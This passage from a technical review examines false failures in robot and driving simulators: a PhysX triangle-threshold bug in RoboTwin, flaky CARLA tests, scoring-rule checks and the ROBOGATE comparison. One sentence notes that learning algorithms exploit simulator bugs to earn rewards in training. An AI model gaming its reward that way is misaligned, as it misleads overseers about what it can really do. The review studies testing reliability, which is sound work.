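Since the two runs are identical up to the change, any later difference comes from the change. Among the episodes with a contact error, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures, which raises LingBot-VA's success rate on the five tasks from 83.1% to 87.3%. As a control, the researchers made the same change in 133 episodes without a contact error, and no outcome changed.

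When the researchers changed the setting from the first step onward, the two failures on the can task that had no contact error also became successes. Changing the setting that early slightly alters the physics during the grasp, which changes everything that follows, so such a replay can't show that the contact error caused a failure.

The replay also can't show how the robot would react to the changed situation. If a bowl no longer flies away, LingBot-VA might produce different movements from the recorded ones. So the engine could still have caused the 19 failures that remained in the replay, and finding out would require new episodes with a repaired engine.

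### Tracing the cause to a threshold

In the can task, the physics engine, PhysX, typically reported that the can overlapped the basket by about 21.5 millimetres when the error began. In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were actually a median of 15 millimetres apart. PhysX removes an overlap within one 4-millisecond step, so correcting one of 21.5 millimetres requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

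The false overlap came from the calculation of the distance between two shapes. Part of this calculation uses triangles, and PhysX 5.3.1 rejects a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* as too thin to use if

|*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres has a value of (0.018²)², or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. The threshold is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so the engine rejects this perfectly good triangle. The distance calculation then stops early with the wrong points, and a later step can turn the gap between the objects into an overlap.

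PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. With that value, the contact code no longer reported any of 20 false overlaps that the researchers had traced, and it still reported four real ones. They then changed only this threshold in RoboTwin's engine and ran new episodes with LingBot-VA and with HyVLA, a vision-language-action model:

| | Original threshold | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
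| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Episodes with a contact error | 12 | 0 |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| Episodes with a contact error | 40 | 1 |

LingBot-VA's improvement could be due to chance. Only 83 starting scenes appeared in both sets. Among these, it succeeded in 8 only with the corrected threshold and in 2 only with the original. If the threshold made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. HyVLA's larger test and the near disappearance of contact errors greatly strengthen the evidence that the correction improved success. The unchanged results on the other tasks suggest that the correction didn't simply make the simulator easier.

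A cruder repair can itself cause failures. When the researchers kept the 1 metre per second limit on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA placed an object in a basket in 10 of 20 episodes, down from 18.

The correction also changed which model looked best. With the original threshold, HyVLA ranked first of five models on the container tasks, although it came fourth on a real robot. The corrected threshold ranked the models in the same order as the real robot trials. This evidence is weaker, because each model had only 30 real trials, and in 200 further simulated episodes HyVLA succeeded 98% of the time, as often as LingBot-VA had.

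### How far the problem extends

Contact errors were much rarer in LIBERO, which uses a different physics engine, MuJoCo. Zhou and colleagues found them in 2 of 400 episodes, so these errors probably explain little of the LIBERO results described earlier. LIBERO has another flaw. In 650 of its 2,000 stored starting scenes, an object begins partly inside the floor or table, and the engine pushes it out. The objects come to rest before the robot starts, and the model π0.5 did about as well in these scenes as in the others.

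People still need to check SimuGuard's flags. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events to be physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, only 26% of the flags they checked in RoboLab and 30% in RoboDojo were real errors. Automatically dropping every flagged failure on those two benchmarks would mostly discard valid results.

### Why a search would probably make this worse

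Zhou and colleagues tested fixed tasks, so their study doesn't show how often a search finds contact errors. A search rewarded for failures would probably move toward scenes that cause them. If a can flies out whenever it rests near a certain part of the basket, scenes with the can there will score well, and the search will produce more of them. Learning algorithms similarly exploit simulator bugs to earn rewards during training.

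A search could also trigger simulator errors that the benchmark doesn't. In one test scene without a robot, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 metres per second, nearly five times the speed that free fall could explain. The corrected threshold made no difference, because the cubes really did overlap. A search that can change the weights of objects might find many such scenes, especially if its fitness function rewards high speeds or forces.

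Simulator errors account for a larger share of recorded failures as robots improve. Suppose the simulator spoils 2% of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If the robot itself fails in 20% of runs, about one recorded failure in fourteen is false. If it fails in only 1%, about two in three are false. Testers should therefore check a new sample of failures after each major improvement, even if an earlier audit found few errors.

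### Identical driving tests with different outcomes

Another kind of false failure appears in one run and not in the next. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random driving tests ten times each in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They fixed the random seeds and other settings where they could. Even so, many tests passed in some runs and failed in others. The table gives the share for the safety requirement with the most such tests:

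| Simulator and driving software | Number of tests | Tests with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 40% |
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 6% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The driving software may be part of the cause. Transfuser steers with a single neural network, while Pylot uses several networks and a conventional controller. Amini and colleagues think small differences between camera images affect Transfuser more, because Pylot's controller can correct some of its networks' errors.

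The researchers also watched videos of 40 tests whose results varied between runs. Only one test included a physically impossible run, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, a vehicle behaved erratically, for instance by spinning around. The remaining 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. The researchers argue that testers should investigate such cases instead of discarding them. A car that hits a cyclist in one of ten nearly identical situations may have a real weakness.

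This variation can distort comparisons between search methods. Pylot came too close to another vehicle in 19 of 1,000 random tests when Amini and colleagues ran each test once, and in 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. A study that reports only the number of failing tests could make the second method look more than three times as good, but it used ten times as many simulations, so it isn't necessarily better.

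More recent work suggests that the problem depends heavily on the simulator. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that the number of safety violations varied over ten runs in 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios, compared with 3 of 1,000 in a simpler simulator, MetaDrive. The two simulators ran different driving software, so the comparison is rough. In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, repeated runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is the way the simulator sets up a scenario. A tester can check for this by comparing the starting states of two runs. Osikowicz and colleagues also say that a known fault in CARLA's collision check may explain some of the inconsistent collision results.

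A search that runs each scenario only once collects some failures that almost never recur. Rerunning each failed scenario ten times usually identifies them. A scenario that fails 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing again in ten runs, while one that fails half the time is almost certain to. Reducing the scenario can also help, since Valle and colleagues found that shorter cases often reproduce a failure more reliably.

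For self-driving software with separate modules, engineers can remove the variation by replaying recorded messages between the modules. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these messages to recreate the inputs of the planning module, which decides where the car should go. Its planning tests detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and gave the same result every time. Replaying the messages lets an engineer study what the planner did in the failing run, but doesn't show how often the full system would fail.

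Testers can also run each scenario in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that a result should be more reliable when both simulators agree. But two simulators can share the same error, and a real failure may appear only in the more accurate one. The paper is therefore best read as support for investigating failures on which the simulators disagree, not for discarding them.

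### Testing the scoring rule with a perfect driver

A scoring rule can penalise good behaviour even when the simulation is accurate. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US had an evolutionary search, Gremlin, that looked for scenarios in which a self-driving car drove poorly. *Diagnosing autonomous vehicle driving criteria with an adversarial evolutionary algorithm* (2021) describes how they used it to test the scoring rule instead.

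The researchers tested the scoring rule they had intended for their trained network by applying it to a "perfect driver", a program that drove around a virtual town in the network's place. This driver was supposed to make no mistakes, so a poor score pointed to a fault in the rule. The scenarios that Gremlin evolved showed that the rule handled turns badly. The researchers kept improving the rule and rerunning Gremlin until they trusted the rule enough to use it on the trained networks.

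A scoring rule might deduct points for every change in steering angle to penalise swerving. A car that turns correctly at a junction would then score worse than one on a straight road. A search using this rule would evolve routes with more and more junctions, and the tester might conclude that the network can't handle junctions.

The method depends on how good the supposedly perfect driver is. If that driver cuts corners, the researchers may loosen the rule until it allows that. The method also finds only rules that are too strict. To find out whether a rule is too lenient, a tester can score a driver with deliberate faults, such as one that brakes late, and check that it scores badly. The published account is short and gives no figures for how much the rule improved.

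### One model with 97.65% and 0% in different simulators

The connection between the robot and the simulator can also cause failures, and a result that Kim (2026) reports in *ROBOGATE* may be an example. ROBOGATE is software for testing robots before deployment, made by Kim's employer, AgentAI. Kim trained Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, where it succeeded in 97.65% of runs. The same model then failed all 68 of ROBOGATE's pick-and-place scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim. Its gripper closed without touching the object every time.

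Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a model that could solve even 5% of such scenarios would have only about a 3% chance of failing all 68. Kim attributes the difference to the simulators' physics, images and objects, and concludes that robots need a separate validation step before use, which ROBOGATE provides.

Several details suggest that the test setup may be at fault:

- All seven models in the study failed every scenario, including 20 with ordinary objects and lighting.
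- Kim trained GR00T with two camera views, one from the front and one from the wrist, but describes only a single screen-capture camera in the test.
- The software converted every model's output into movement with the same scale, at most 2 centimetres per unit. If a model had learned that one unit means 5 centimetres, the arm would move only 40% as far as intended.
- Kim says that the scene and camera were the same in both simulators, but also names different objects, table layouts and camera positions as causes of the gap.

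Kim rules out a fault in the setup because a scripted controller solved all 68 scenarios. That shows the tasks are possible and the simulated arm works. But Kim doesn't say that this controller used the camera images or the conversion from model output to movement, and its success can't rule out a fault in a part it didn't use.

The most informative control would be to run the original LIBERO tasks through ROBOGATE's own camera and movement software. If GR00T still succeeded about 97% of the time, that software would be working correctly, and the failures would have to come from the new scenes or simulator. If its success rate dropped to zero, the software would be the cause. An easier test is to replay the movements from a successful LIBERO demonstration and check that the simulated arm follows the same path.

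If the connection passed, the next step would be to rebuild a LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim with the same objects and cameras. Success there would suggest that ROBOGATE's unfamiliar scenes caused the original failures, while failure would suggest that the simulator's physics or images did. The published comparison changes everything at once, so it can't separate these explanations.

Other results show that such models can work in Isaac Sim. In SimuGuard's audit of RoboLab, which also uses Isaac Sim, a version of π0.5 succeeded in 28.1% of 2,400 episodes and a later version of GR00T in 8.8%. Those models had different training and tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a mismatch in the setup seems the more likely explanation for seven scores of exactly zero. The model may also be weak, since LIBERO-PRO found that just moving the objects within the original simulator can bring success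 rates close to zero.

The ROBOGATE score gives a robot 25 points for never colliding, even if the robot never moves. GR00T scored 49 out of 100 without picking anything up, including these 25 points, which Kim presents as a sign of safer behaviour.

### Unrealistic and unavoidable failures

A common objection to evolved test cases is that they could never happen, or that no robot could have passed them. These are separate problems. For example, a pedestrian who runs at 15 metres per second is unrealistic, but a careful robot might still avoid hitting them. A person could fall from a balcony onto a moving robot, and the robot would have no way to avoid the collision.

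Physical limits on the scenario remove some unrealistic cases. The attacks on ANYmal, for instance, stayed within about the largest orientation error that the researchers had measured on the real robot. But separate limits on each value still allow unrealistic combinations. ROBOGATE varies an object's size from 2 to 12 centimetres and its mass from 0.05 to 2 kilograms independently, so it could produce a 2-centimetre cube with a mass of 2 kilograms, about 13 times as dense as gold. Kim acknowledges that mass and size are related in real objects. A tester could avoid such cases by choosing the size and density, then calculating the mass.

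Some searches repair invalid scenarios, as Q-DEG does when it moves a bowl back next to the plate that the instruction mentions. Others, such as adaptive stress testing, favour likely disturbances. Both approaches make the cases more believable, but neither guarantees that the robot could have avoided the failure.

A tester can show that a failure was avoidable by finding a safe behaviour in the same scenario. *Generating avoidable collision scenarios for testing autonomous driving systems* (2020), by Calò and colleagues, searched specifically for avoidable collisions. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) altered recorded drives to cause accidents, then looked for safe paths the car could have taken. An ideal self-driving system could have avoided more than 90% of these accidents by acting about two seconds before the collision.

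Finding a safe path proves that the collision was avoidable in the simulator, but failing to find one doesn't prove it was unavoidable, because the search may have missed one. The proof also relies on hindsight, so the path may swerve before a pedestrian has come into view. That is physically possible, but the car had no information at that point that called for swerving.

Simpler rules have the same weakness. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before a collision and counts it as avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more clear road ahead than

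*v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where *v* is its speed in metres per second. The first term is the braking distance and the second is a safety margin. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, this comes to 16.3 metres. Now suppose another car cuts in 5 metres ahead, one second before the crash. The road was clear until then, so the rule calls the collision avoidable, although the driver had no reason to brake. The researchers themselves call the result weak evidence that a scenario exposes a weakness the developers could correct.

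Looking at only the last two seconds can also make a collision seem unavoidable when it wasn't. In the corridor, the robot drives at 1 metre per second. If a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second steps out when the robot's centre is 0.9 metres short of the pedestrian's path, the robot can't avoid a collision even by braking without delay. But if it had slowed to 0.3 metres per second before the doorway, it would have stopped in time, even with its usual reaction time of 0.8 seconds. Knowing that it couldn't see into the doorway was enough reason to slow down, even if it didn't know anyone was coming. A tester who discarded this case as impossible to survive would have missed that the robot's main fault was its speed.
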